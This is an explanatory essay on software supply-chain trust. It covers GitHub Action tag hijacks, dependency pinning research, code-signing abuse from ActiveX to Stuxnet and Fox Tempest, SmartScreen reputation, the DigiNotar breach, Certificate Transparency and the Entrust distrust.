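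Figures from the security company Endor Labs don't show how many projects the pins saved. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the company found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Some of the other 396 had pinned a commit and others had run the action before the attacker moved the tags, but the figures don't separate the two groups.

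Most users hadn't pinned the action to a commit. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, collected 85,000 workflow changes that mentioned the action over six months, and only 30% used a commit hash. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) covered actions in general and found that 6.3% of 382 sampled workflows pinned at least one action to a commit, while 93.7% used at least one tag. The gap may be partly due to GitGuardian counting changes instead of workflows, since a project that pins has to edit its workflow file every time it updates the action.

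The cleanup was slightly harder for the few users who had pinned the malicious commit, because they had to change the hash by hand. According to OSV, a public database of software flaws, workflows that used tags became safe again once the maintainers repaired the tags.

A year later an attacker used the same method against Trivy, a security scanner. Mondoo reports that on March 19, 2026 the attacker used stolen credentials to move 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action to code that stole credentials. By then administrators could require pins through a policy that GitHub (2025) announced in August 2025, which makes a workflow fail if it uses an action without a full commit hash. GitHub was also introducing immutable releases, whose tags the publisher can't move. Immutable releases would make a version tag about as dependable as a commit hash, but only for publishers who turn the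 feature on.

### The cost of staying on an old commit

Suppose version 1.4 of the invoice reader has a flaw that lets a specially made PDF read other files on the computer. The developer fixes it in version 1.5. If the catalogue still lists the commit for 1.4, the bookkeeper stays exposed, and attackers may learn about the flaw from the published fix. Pinning reduces the risk of a malicious update but adds some risk from old flaws.

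*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured this trade-off in npm, the JavaScript registry. An npm project lists its direct dependencies, the packages it uses, and indirectly receives the packages those depend on. For each direct dependency, the list can give an exact version (pinning) or a range from which npm takes the newest release (floating).

The study used 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub. For each, the researchers took its real dependency list and made a second list with every direct dependency pinned. They then used npm to work out what it would have installed from each list on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They assumed that nobody updated the pins during the year.

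| Average per project | Original list | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Floating dependencies are those that could automatically bring in a malicious update. Pinning reduced their average number by only 1%, while dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose by 27%. The benefit is small because a project controls only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub project in the study had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones.

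For large projects, pinning actually increased the number of floating dependencies. He and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which F is the number of floating dependencies and N is the number of packages installed. Pinning changes ln(F + 1) by

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(N).

For a project with 50 packages this is about −0.19, or 17% fewer floating dependencies, and for one with 2,000 packages it is about +0.12, or 13% more. The paper puts the crossover at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

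The increase comes from the way npm resolves version conflicts. If a project pins a date library at version 1.2 but another of its packages needs at least 1.3, npm installs two versions of the library. Each can bring in further packages, many of which aren't pinned. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning there to help little but do no harm.

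The paper's title is broader than its result, which is that pinning only the direct dependencies is futile. He and colleagues recommend that applications use a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. Among the GitHub projects, 44% had one. They assumed that nobody maintained the pins, so a team that reviews updates promptly would have fewer outdated and vulnerable packages than the table shows.

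A plugin's commit pin works like a lock file for everything in the plugin's folder, but it doesn't cover packages that the invoice reader's start command downloads from npm. The developer could put those packages in the repository, or include a lock file and have the start command follow it. Otherwise, a thief who takes over one of the packages can attack the bookkeeper without changing the plugin.

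He and colleagues also simulated attacks on the 1,000 npm packages with the widest reach. On average, an attack would affect 1.93% of all npm downloads. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, the average damage would fall by 30%. If those maintainers could also fix the indirect dependencies for everyone downstream, which npm doesn't currently allow, it would fall by 76%. The researchers assumed that reviewers catch every malicious update and approve every good one without delay, which is too much to expect in practice. Still, the results support the idea behind a reviewed marketplace, that a small group can do the checking for a large one.

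### Automatic updates move the pin

A marketplace can limit the problems caused by old versions by updating the pinned hash with each release. If a reviewer reads version 1.5 first, the new pin is as good as the old one. But if a script copies in the newest commit's hash every night, the catalogue still contains a 40-character hash, though nobody has read the code it identifies. The firm would then be trusting whoever can publish to the repository, and the bookkeeper couldn't tell that from the catalogue entry.

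Automation of this sort helped the attacker in the tj-actions compromise. The project used Renovate, a bot that proposes updates to dependencies. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker disguised the malicious commit as the bot's work and added it to a genuine proposal from the bot. The project then merged the proposal automatically. If a user's own update bot had replaced a good hash with the malicious one that day, the pin would no longer have protected that user.

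### Waiting a few days

A firm can also accept updates automatically, but only after they have been public for some days, in the hope that somebody else discovers any malicious release in that time. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a setting for this delay.

A client that accepts only releases at least three days old would have skipped the malicious code in the recent attacks on two popular tools, tj-actions and Trivy. The malicious tj-actions code was available for about 21 hours. Mondoo reports that the malicious Trivy components were available for about 3, 4, 10 and 12 hours. A client that checks for updates once a day, at a random time, has a 50% chance of checking during a 12-hour period.

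Other malicious packages last much longer. He and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of 209 days before removal. Popular components probably have more people watching them, so a short delay protects users of obscure components less. If only forty firms use the invoice reader, a malicious release could easily go unnoticed during a three-day wait.

Waiting also depends on other people installing the release sooner and exposing any attack. Sharma's company discovered the tj-actions attack because its monitoring tool detected an unexpected network connection while a workflow was running the malicious code. If every user had delayed for three days, that evidence would have appeared three days later. A delay is more useful where researchers scan new releases, because they can find malicious code before anyone installs it.

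The marketplace or client should record when it first received each commit hash, and the firm should count the days from then. In the tj-actions attack, old version numbers pointed to new code, so a rule based on the age of v1.0.0 would have accepted the new code immediately. The date inside a commit is also unreliable, because the commit's author can set it to anything.

Urgent security fixes need an exception, since waiting three extra days can be dangerous if attackers are already using a flaw. The developer's own description shouldn't be enough to justify one, because a thief could label a malicious release as an urgent fix. A public warning from an independent party is a better reason, although it may come late or not at all. Anthropic released its fix for Plugin4Shell on June 16 without mentioning it in the release notes, and AIR published the flaw three months later. A firm that updated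 Claude Code three days after every release would have had the fix by June 19, while one that waited for a public warning would have remained exposed until September.

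## Signed programs on Windows, from ActiveX to Stuxnet

A commit pin holds back each new version until somebody has read it. Windows has long used a quicker check that verifies who released a program but doesn't review what the program does. Microsoft (1996) announced this system, Authenticode, with the certificate authority VeriSign in August 1996. An honest developer can release an update the same day, but so can anyone who gets hold of the developer's key.

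### From certificate to timestamp

Authenticode relies on ordinary signatures and certificates. A certificate authority checks the company, and the company signs its program. Windows verifies the signature and can then show the user the company's name. The company's signing tool can also add a timestamp by sending a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The company ships the signed timestamp with the program.

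The first version had no timestamps. Microsoft's *Important Release Information* explains why version 2.0 added them in 1997: once a certificate had expired, Windows couldn't tell whether the publisher had signed the program before or after that date. With a timestamp, a program signed before the certificate expires stays valid for years afterward. This saves developers from re-signing old software, but it also keeps signed malware valid. Signature algorithms can also become less secure over time. The industry has retired the once-common 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used signature algorithm, as too weak.

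### The Exploder control

Microsoft designed Authenticode mainly for ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install through Internet Explorer. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) promised that users could learn who had published a control and confirm that nobody had tampered with it. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, the browser checked the signature only at download, and an installed control had unrestricted access to the computer. Java, the rival technology, ran programs from the web in a browser sandbox that kept them away from the user's files, no matter who had written the programs.

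Fred McLain, a programmer in Seattle, wrote an ActiveX control named Exploder to show the danger. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 normally and, on computers that allowed it, switched off the power. McLain posted it unsigned on June 17, 1996. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Gonzalez (1996) described clicking on it that August and getting a warning that it was unsigned and might contain viruses. McLain then obtained an individual publisher's certificate from VeriSign and had posted a signed version by August 23. The signed control passed Authenticode's check because VeriSign had certified McLain's name and the signature was correct, but it still turned off the computer.

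Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) replied that the industry needed accountability. A user who knows the author can decide whether to install a control and knows whom to blame afterwards. This was reasonable, because a program in a strict sandbox couldn't open the user's spreadsheets, and people who wanted more useful software had to trust somebody, as they already did when they bought boxed software. Users could also see McLain's name on the Exploder.

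A contributor to the RISKS Forum, an online digest about the dangers of computers, answered in 1997 that accountability was "a potential, not a reality". A victim might have no record to use as evidence, and software companies had rarely faced serious legal liability for their products. Java could limit what a program did whether or not it was signed, although the contributor admitted that fine-grained limits might still take custom programming. By then Java had code signing too, so the dispute was over whether a signature could replace limits on access.

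The Exploder was a mild test of accountability, since McLain used his own name and did little harm. It works much less well if the attacker signs with someone else's key.

### Stuxnet's two certificates

Stuxnet was a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes it as an attack on industrial control systems, such as those in power plants, that reprogrammed the equipment and hid the changes from its operators. To hide on Windows, Stuxnet installed drivers, which are programs with deep access to the operating system. The attackers had signed one driver with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker, and a later one with a key belonging to JMicron, also a Taiwanese chip maker. F-Secure, a security company, passed on the observation that both firms had offices in the same science park. Anyone who checked the signatures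 would have found the names of two real hardware companies, neither of which had written the worm.

VeriSign revoked both certificates in July 2010. The security company Kaspersky warned on its research site, Securelist, that this would only prevent new signatures, and that "the driver will still load without any warning". Windows probably didn't check revocation lists when it loaded drivers. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras report in *Certified Malware* (2017) that the revocation of Realtek's certificate took effect from the date the attackers had signed the malware, so it also invalidated every legitimate program signed with that certificate after that date.

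### The revocation date

Revoking a stolen key's certificate can break legitimate programs, because the thief and the owner sign with the same key and Windows can distinguish their programs only by date. The certificate authority has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Timestamped programs signed before that date stay valid, while those signed later become invalid.

Say the developer of the invoice reader gets a certificate on January 1, then signs version 1.4 in March and version 1.5 in July. A thief copies the key and signs malware on June 2. The authority finds out in September and has these choices:

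| Effective date of revocation | Version 1.4, March | Thief's malware, June 2 | Version 1.5, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| June 1 | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| August 1 | Valid | Valid | Valid |

A hard revocation is backdated to the day the certificate was issued, while a soft one takes effect from a later date. June 1 looks like the best compromise, but the authority knows only about malware that somebody has found. If the thief also signed a file on May 20, that file stays valid. A hard revocation invalidates everything signed with the certificate, so the developer has to sign every version again with a new one and get it to every customer. This gives a developer who discovers a theft some reason not to report it.

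In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found 62 certificates whose effective revocation date was set too late, so 402 pieces of signed malware remained valid after the revocation. Certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared.

News of a revocation also has to reach the user's computer. In 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to an impostor. It soon revoked them, but the certificates didn't contain the address of VeriSign's revocation list, so browsers couldn't find it. Microsoft pointed out that Windows remembered a user's trust by certificate rather than by company name, so even someone who had agreed to trust Microsoft's real certificate would see a new warning for the impostor's. Later certificates had the same problem, and *The Broken Shield* lists 788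 that gave clients no way to check for revocation.

### How much malware carries a valid signature

*Certified Malware* was the first systematic count of signed malware. It started with about 70 million files from the antivirus reports of Symantec, a security company, of which 1,053,114 were signed. It excluded adware and similar nuisances, along with files that lacked usable records, and examined the remaining 153,853. It counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products had flagged it and no more than 10% of their labels suggested merely unwanted software.

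This left 325 files, of which 136 had defective signatures, often because the attacker had copied the signature from another program. Windows recognises such a signature as false, but when the researchers added copied signatures to known ransomware, 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least one of the altered files. The other 189 files had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

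To work out how attackers had obtained each certificate, the researchers looked at what else it had been used to sign. A certificate found on both honest programs and malware had probably been stolen from a legitimate owner. Of the 75 certificates found on both, the researchers judged that 72 had been compromised. The other three belonged to developers whose computers were infected with Induc, a virus that inserts itself into programs built with the Delphi programming tool. These developers unknowingly signed the virus themselves, much as the login program's developers would have done in Thompson's compiler attack. Induc had reached 93,016 computers, only 180 of which were used to build Delphi programs.

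When a certificate had been used only to sign malware, the researchers looked up the company in business directories. They concluded that attackers had obtained 22 certificates by impersonating real companies or people and five by setting up shell companies. One of the impersonated firms was a Korean delivery service, which had no reason to expect anyone to sign software in its name.

Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. They had revoked 80% of those issued to shell companies, 41% of those obtained with stolen identities and 15% of those with compromised keys. This order makes sense because revoking a shell company's certificate harms no honest customers. But it also means that authorities acted least often against the malware signed with the most convincing names. When the researchers wrote to 23 owners of compromised certificates, eight replied, and five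 of those hadn't known about the abuse.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how long abused certificates last, from the first malware each one signed to its revocation, adjusting for certificates not yet revoked. About 4% were revoked within the first day. The share still unrevoked then fell slowly to 80% after 5.6 years and stayed there. All 111 certificates had expired by the time of the study, yet 109 of the 189 correctly signed files still passed as valid.

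The sample is small and comes from one company's customers. The strict definition of malware also excludes new or rare attacks that few antivirus products recognise. Lowering the threshold from 20 products to five would have given the researchers 1,136 files.

In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 3.2 million signed malicious files. They found 11,797 certificates from public authorities that attackers had used to sign malware. Authorities had revoked 2,072 of them, or 17.6%, compared with 24% in the older study. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that revocation has got worse, because Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus products flagged it. They also found that about 91,000 of 228,000 malware files still passed Windows'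 own signature check.

Certificate owners rarely seem to notice a theft. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were used to sign legitimate programs after the theft. Each of these programs adds to the damage that revoking the certificate later would do.

Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority signs its revocation lists with a key that has its own certificate, which eventually expires. The authority may then have to destroy the key under its own rules, after which it can't produce a list that Windows will accept, while the malware's timestamps remain valid. One major authority confirmed to the researchers that it couldn't revoke a certificate for this reason. Of the 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for this problem.

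### Malware signing as a service

Attackers who can't steal a signing key can buy access to one. In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Gates and colleagues studied four leading black-market sellers of signing certificates. *The Broken Shield* gives prices of $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for one with Extended Validation (EV), which requires stricter checks on the applicant.

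By 2025 a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest had turned this trade into a service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a website where customers uploaded malware and got it back signed, on plans costing $5,000 to $9,000. The signatures came from Microsoft's signing service, Artifact Signing, which normally costs about $10 a month. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. One customer bought advertisements for a fake Microsoft Teams installer that the service had signed. The installer opened a back door on the victim's computer, and in some cases the attackers then installed ransomware.

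Microsoft has revoked more than 1,000 of Fox Tempest's certificates, and in May 2026 it seized the group's website. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the operators responded by trying to move their customers to another signing service. Zhao and colleagues had found unusually little abuse of certificates from Microsoft and suggested that the company might be very good at preventing it, but their data end in October 2024, about seven months before Fox Tempest began operating.

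The group's certificates were valid for only 72 hours. A short life limits how long a thief can keep signing, but a timestamp keeps the malware's signature valid after the certificate expires. A short life also means that a hard revocation can't break more than three days of legitimately signed software. The rest of the industry is slowly moving toward shorter certificates. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025) announced that the maximum life would fall from 39 months to 459 days in February 2026.

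Stricter identity checks haven't stopped the abuse either. In April 2026 attackers got EV certificates by tricking DigiCert's support staff, and the company revoked 60 certificates, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*. That November, Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), an analysis by an AI agent on a personal blog, described malware signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. The victim had no occasion to see that name, which might have made a careful user suspicious. The file they opened was a genuine copy of Microsoft Word, which then loaded the malicious component from the same folder.

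Attackers sometimes need no certificate of their own. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* describes a 2025 case involving ScreenConnect, a legitimate ConnectWise program for controlling a computer remotely. Attackers changed the server it connected to and offered it as a financial company's desktop app. They put the new address in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so ConnectWise's signature remained valid, although a hash of the whole file would have changed.

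### SmartScreen's two records

A valid signature proves little about safety, so Windows's SmartScreen feature also checks a downloaded program's track record before it runs. According to Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*, the feature uses two records, one for the file's hash and one for the certificate used to sign it. Either can cause a warning if it is bad or unknown. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for a good record, but says that building one can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations.

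The choice of record matters a great deal to a small developer. If the invoice reader gets 60 downloads a week and SmartScreen stops warning users after 300 clean installations (an invented figure), the warnings for version 1.4 end after five weeks. But if the developer releases a new, unsigned version every four weeks, each release has a new hash, so its count starts at zero and reaches only 240 downloads before the next release replaces it. Every customer sees a warning, and the bookkeeper learns to click past it.

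If the developer signs every release with the same certificate, their downloads count toward one total. That total reaches 300 during the fifth week, and later versions may then open without a warning on their first day. Malware signed with a stolen key gets the same benefit, even if it has never run anywhere, because it inherits the good record the developer built over months of harmless releases.

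| New file | Record under its hash | Record under the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's version 1.5 | Starts at zero | Carries over |
| Malware signed with the stolen key | Starts at zero | Carries over |
| The developer's next version, after someone detects the malware | Starts at zero | Bad, because of the thief |

The last row follows from Haber's warning to developers in *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates* (2012) that signing malware removes the good reputation of both the file and the certificate. The developer can start again with a new certificate, but every certificate has to build its own reputation, according to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024). Honest developers also have to start again at each renewal, which the new 459-day limit requires at least every 15 months. A three-day certificate from Artifact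 Signing couldn't collect weeks of history. Microsoft says that reputation does accumulate with that service, so SmartScreen presumably attaches it to the publisher's verified identity.

From about 2013 to 2019, developers could skip the wait by paying for an EV certificate. SmartScreen gave every file signed with one a good reputation from the start, based only on the certificate authority's identity check. This may partly explain why EV certificates cost so much more on the black market in 2018. Microsoft ended this in 2020, and EV certificates now have to build a record like any other.

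SmartScreen also checks only the main file the user opens. In the chiropractor case that file was Microsoft Word, which has about as good a record as any program on Windows. Smart App Control, a newer Windows 11 feature, checks the signatures of all program files, including components that load later, but the malicious component had a valid signature.

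## The DigiNotar breach and public certificate logs

Certificate authorities also vouch for websites, and the bookkeeper relies on them whenever the agent calls a remote tool server. An authority issues a web certificate for a domain name such as google.com. When a client connects, the server sends its certificate and proves it holds the matching private key, so the client knows it has reached the right address.

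### Any authority can vouch for any site

To get a certificate, a site's owner must show a certificate authority that they control the domain, for example by adding a random value to the domain's public records. The owner can choose any authority that browsers accept, and so can an attacker. *Chrome 68 is deprecating HPKP* notes that browsers trusted both the Dutch government and the Hong Kong post office, so either could technically have issued a certificate for google.com.

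A site gains little by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can attack the most careless one instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. In 2011, a break-in at DigiNotar, a small authority, exposed users of Google, which wasn't its customer.

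### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and the government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the security company Fox-IT's reconstruction of the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, including one that covered all addresses under google.com.

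DigiNotar discovered the problem on July 19, after repairing a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. Staff revoked the false certificates they found but missed the Google certificate, and by the end of July they believed they had contained the break-in.

Large-scale use of that certificate began on August 4. The attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into numerical addresses, so that people trying to reach Google arrived at an impostor site. The certificate made the site look genuine, so the attacker could steal passwords and read email. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

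The count comes from DigiNotar's own status server, which browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. It received 654,313 requests about the false Google certificate and returned "good". That was the standard response for any serial number DigiNotar hadn't revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. On September 1, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for every number missing from its records. If the company had compared the requests with those records in early August, it could have found the certificate weeks sooner.

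### Chrome's built-in keys

On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome. The browser had a built-in list of the keys allowed to sign certificates for Google's sites. DigiNotar's key wasn't on the list, so Chrome blocked the connection. Browsers without the list would have accepted the certificate. DigiNotar revoked it the next day, 50 days after the intruder had issued it.

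Chrome pinned the keys behind Google's certificates rather than the content of Google's pages, so Google could change its sites freely. The pin protected Chrome users from a failure of publisher trust, and one user's report alerted everyone else. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), the built-in keys also helped expose a certificate that the authority TURKTRUST had issued by mistake in 2012.

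Revoking individual certificates couldn't repair the damage at DigiNotar. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with their logs, so the investigators couldn't be sure they had found every false certificate. The intruder could also have given false certificates the same serial numbers as genuine ones, and revocation lists identify certificates by serial number. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, so browsers also stopped accepting its honest customers' certificates. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

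### Why websites stopped pinning keys

Google could pin its own keys because it made the browser and could correct a mistake with an update. It couldn't do this by hand for every website. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP, RFC 7469) let each site set its own pins. As Helme explains in *The death knell for HPKP*, the site sent the browser a list of key fingerprints, and for a set period the browser accepted the site only if its certificate chain included a key matching one of them. Like pinned tool definitions, HPKP relied on trust on first use.

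Suppose the developer of the invoice reader pins two keys for a year and then loses both in a disk failure. The developer can get a new, valid certificate the same day, but returning visitors' browsers will reject it until the pin expires. The developer can't send those browsers a corrected pin, because they close the connection before receiving it. *Smashing Magazine* had a similar problem when it set its pins for 365 days and then replaced an expiring certificate. Browsers that had stored the old pins rejected the new certificate.

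An attacker who briefly impersonated a site with a false certificate could also pin keys, telling visitors' browsers to accept only the attacker's keys. Those visitors would remain locked out after the owner regained control, even if the site had never used HPKP. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, knew of no such attack but proposed removing HPKP from Chrome, partly because owners found it hard to choose pins that would keep working. A scan in August 2016 had found only 375 of the million most popular sites using it. Chrome 72 dropped HPKP, according to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72*.

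One reply to Palmer argued that two years was far too short a trial for a web security standard. Another pointed out that most site operators fear going offline much more than interception, which probably would have kept adoption low however long Google waited. A client that pins tool definitions has an easier task because it can show the user what changed and ask for approval, whereas a website's visitor can't tell whether an unfamiliar key is genuine.

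### How a certificate log works

Palmer recommended that sites rely on Certificate Transparency instead. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, had proposed public logs of every certificate, so that a site's owner could look for ones they never requested. The Certificate Transparency project describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The site's owner requests a certificate and proves control of the domain.
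2. The authority creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. The authority submits the precertificate to several logs.
4. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
5. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the owner.
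6. The browser checks the timestamps when it connects to the site. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
7. Each log adds the entry to its records and signs a hash that covers all of them.
8. Monitors, which are services that read the logs, alert owners who have subscribed to news about their domains.

The hash in step 7 comes from a Merkle tree. The log hashes each certificate, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing or removing any certificate changes the root. This is the tree for eight certificates, where H(1-2) means the hash that covers certificates 1 and 2:

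```
                  root
            /              \
        H(1-4)            H(5-8)
        /    \            /    \
   H(1-2)   H(3-4)   H(5-6)   H(7-8)
    /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
   1    2   3    4   5    6   7    8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To check certificate 3, an auditor computes its hash and gets three more from the log: the hash of certificate 4, H(1-2) and H(5-8). Combining the hashes of certificates 3 and 4 gives H(3-4). Combining that with H(1-2) gives H(1-4), and combining H(1-4) with H(5-8) gives the root. If the result equals the root that the log signed, certificate 3 is in the tree.

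Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For n certificates, a proof needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. Since 2^30 is about one billion, a log of about one billion certificates needs about 30. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes up 960 bytes, while a list of all billion hashes would take up 32 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H(1-4), when the log had four certificates. Now that there are eight, the log supplies H(5-8), and the auditor combines the two hashes. If the result equals the new root, the first four certificates are unchanged.

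The proof needs more hashes if the old root no longer appears in the tree. If the auditor saved the root after three certificates, the log has to supply H(1-2), the hashes of certificates 3 and 4, and H(5-8). The auditor uses H(1-2) and the hash of certificate 3 to rebuild the old root, and all four hashes to rebuild the new one. For a billion certificates, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

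A dishonest log operator could try to show browsers one tree and monitors another. The operator would have to sign two roots that no consistency proof could connect, and anyone who obtained both could prove the fraud. But a browser ordinarily relies on the log's signed promise to add a certificate, because waiting for proof that it was added would slow down every connection. A false certificate can therefore work for up to a day before it has to appear in a log.

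### Detection after the fact

Logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledged. But logs would probably have helped in the DigiNotar case, because 25 days passed between the first false certificates and the large-scale interception. Under today's rules, the intruder would have needed to log the Google certificate before Chrome or Safari would accept it, and Google could have learned of it within about a day. An intruder who knew this could issue the certificate just before the attack, but would then have hours or days, rather than weeks, to use it.

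One critic of Palmer's proposal objected that nobody would check the logs on behalf of a small site. Subscription monitors partly address this. They can alert the invoice developer to each new certificate, and the developer should recognise any that they didn't request. The developer still has to read the alert, get the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, and hope that browsers learn of the revocation. Some package registries now use similar logs for software releases.

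### Revocation checks that browsers skip

To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser can download the issuing authority's list of revoked certificates or ask the authority's status server about that certificate. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained in ImperialViolet (2011) that if browsers insisted on an answer, an outage at one authority could take down large parts of the web. Browsers therefore accepted the certificate if no answer came, a policy known as soft-fail. By 2014, every browser did this (ImperialViolet, 2014).

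Soft-fail offers little protection during an attack, because an attacker who can redirect the bookkeeper's traffic can usually also block the request to the status server, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared soft-fail in ImperialViolet (2012) to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks also slowed browsing, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds, and they can reveal to an authority which sites a person visits.

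Clausing noted in 2012 that after the worst breaches, browser makers shipped new versions without the affected authorities. This method can remove an authority like DigiNotar, but it would be a cumbersome way to handle every small site that loses a key.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

A certificate that expires soon needs revoking less often. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree rules for web certificates, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

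| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 to March 14, 2027 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 to March 14, 2029 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit is now in force. DigiCert plans to move to 99 days on March 1, 2027, two weeks before the next deadline.

Expiry is more effective on the web than in Windows code signing, where a timestamp can keep the signature on malware valid for years. A web server must present a current certificate at each connection. If thieves steal keys at random points in a certificate's life, shorter lifetimes cut the average time left to use them from 199 days to about 24. Browsers can enforce expiry without contacting anyone, but sites will need to automate renewal or risk going offline.

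Authorities will also have to recheck control of a domain more often. They could previously rely on a check for up to 398 days, and the ballot gradually reduces this to 10. This matters when a domain changes hands, because the previous owner may still have a valid certificate for it.

Short certificate lifetimes wouldn't have done much against DigiNotar's intruder. If the certificate issued on July 10 had lasted 47 days, it would have expired around August 26, three days before DigiNotar revoked it. While the intruder controlled the servers, they could also have issued spare certificates with later start dates.

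### Entrust's record

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost the browsers' trust in 2024 because of how it handled a series of mistakes. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* describes the largest, in which Entrust issued about 26,668 certificates without a required link to its policies. Entrust at first kept issuing them and proposed changing the rule, arguing that the omission didn't affect security. The rules required it to revoke the certificates within five days, but by May 1 it had revoked only 55% of them.

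Entrust had also been late with revocations in 2020 and had promised to improve. Ristić (2024) wrote in *Entrust in Trouble* that one or two such problems are no big deal if an authority handles them well, but that Entrust had made promises and broken them. On June 27, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures. Mozilla followed in July. Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's latest commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

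Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) attributed the errors to a misreading of the rules and called some of them "non-security related". A missing link probably didn't endanger anyone, but an authority that can't promptly revoke thousands of harmless certificates may be just as slow with dangerous ones, so the record was relevant to future safety. Browser makers could judge that record because authorities have to report their mistakes publicly, and they also compared Entrust's conduct with its promises from four years earlier. Such comparisons can reveal gradual decline, but they would give no warning of a sudden break-in at an authority with a clean record.

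Since nobody thought Entrust was an immediate danger, the browser makers could avoid the disruption caused by DigiNotar's removal by letting certificates issued before a cut-off date work until they expired. The cut-off was November 11 for Chrome, November 15 for Apple and November 30 for Firefox. Chrome judged a certificate's age by its log timestamps, which Entrust couldn't backdate on its own. *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) reports that Firefox used the start date Entrust wrote in the certificate and didn't yet require logging, so backdating might have gone unnoticed.

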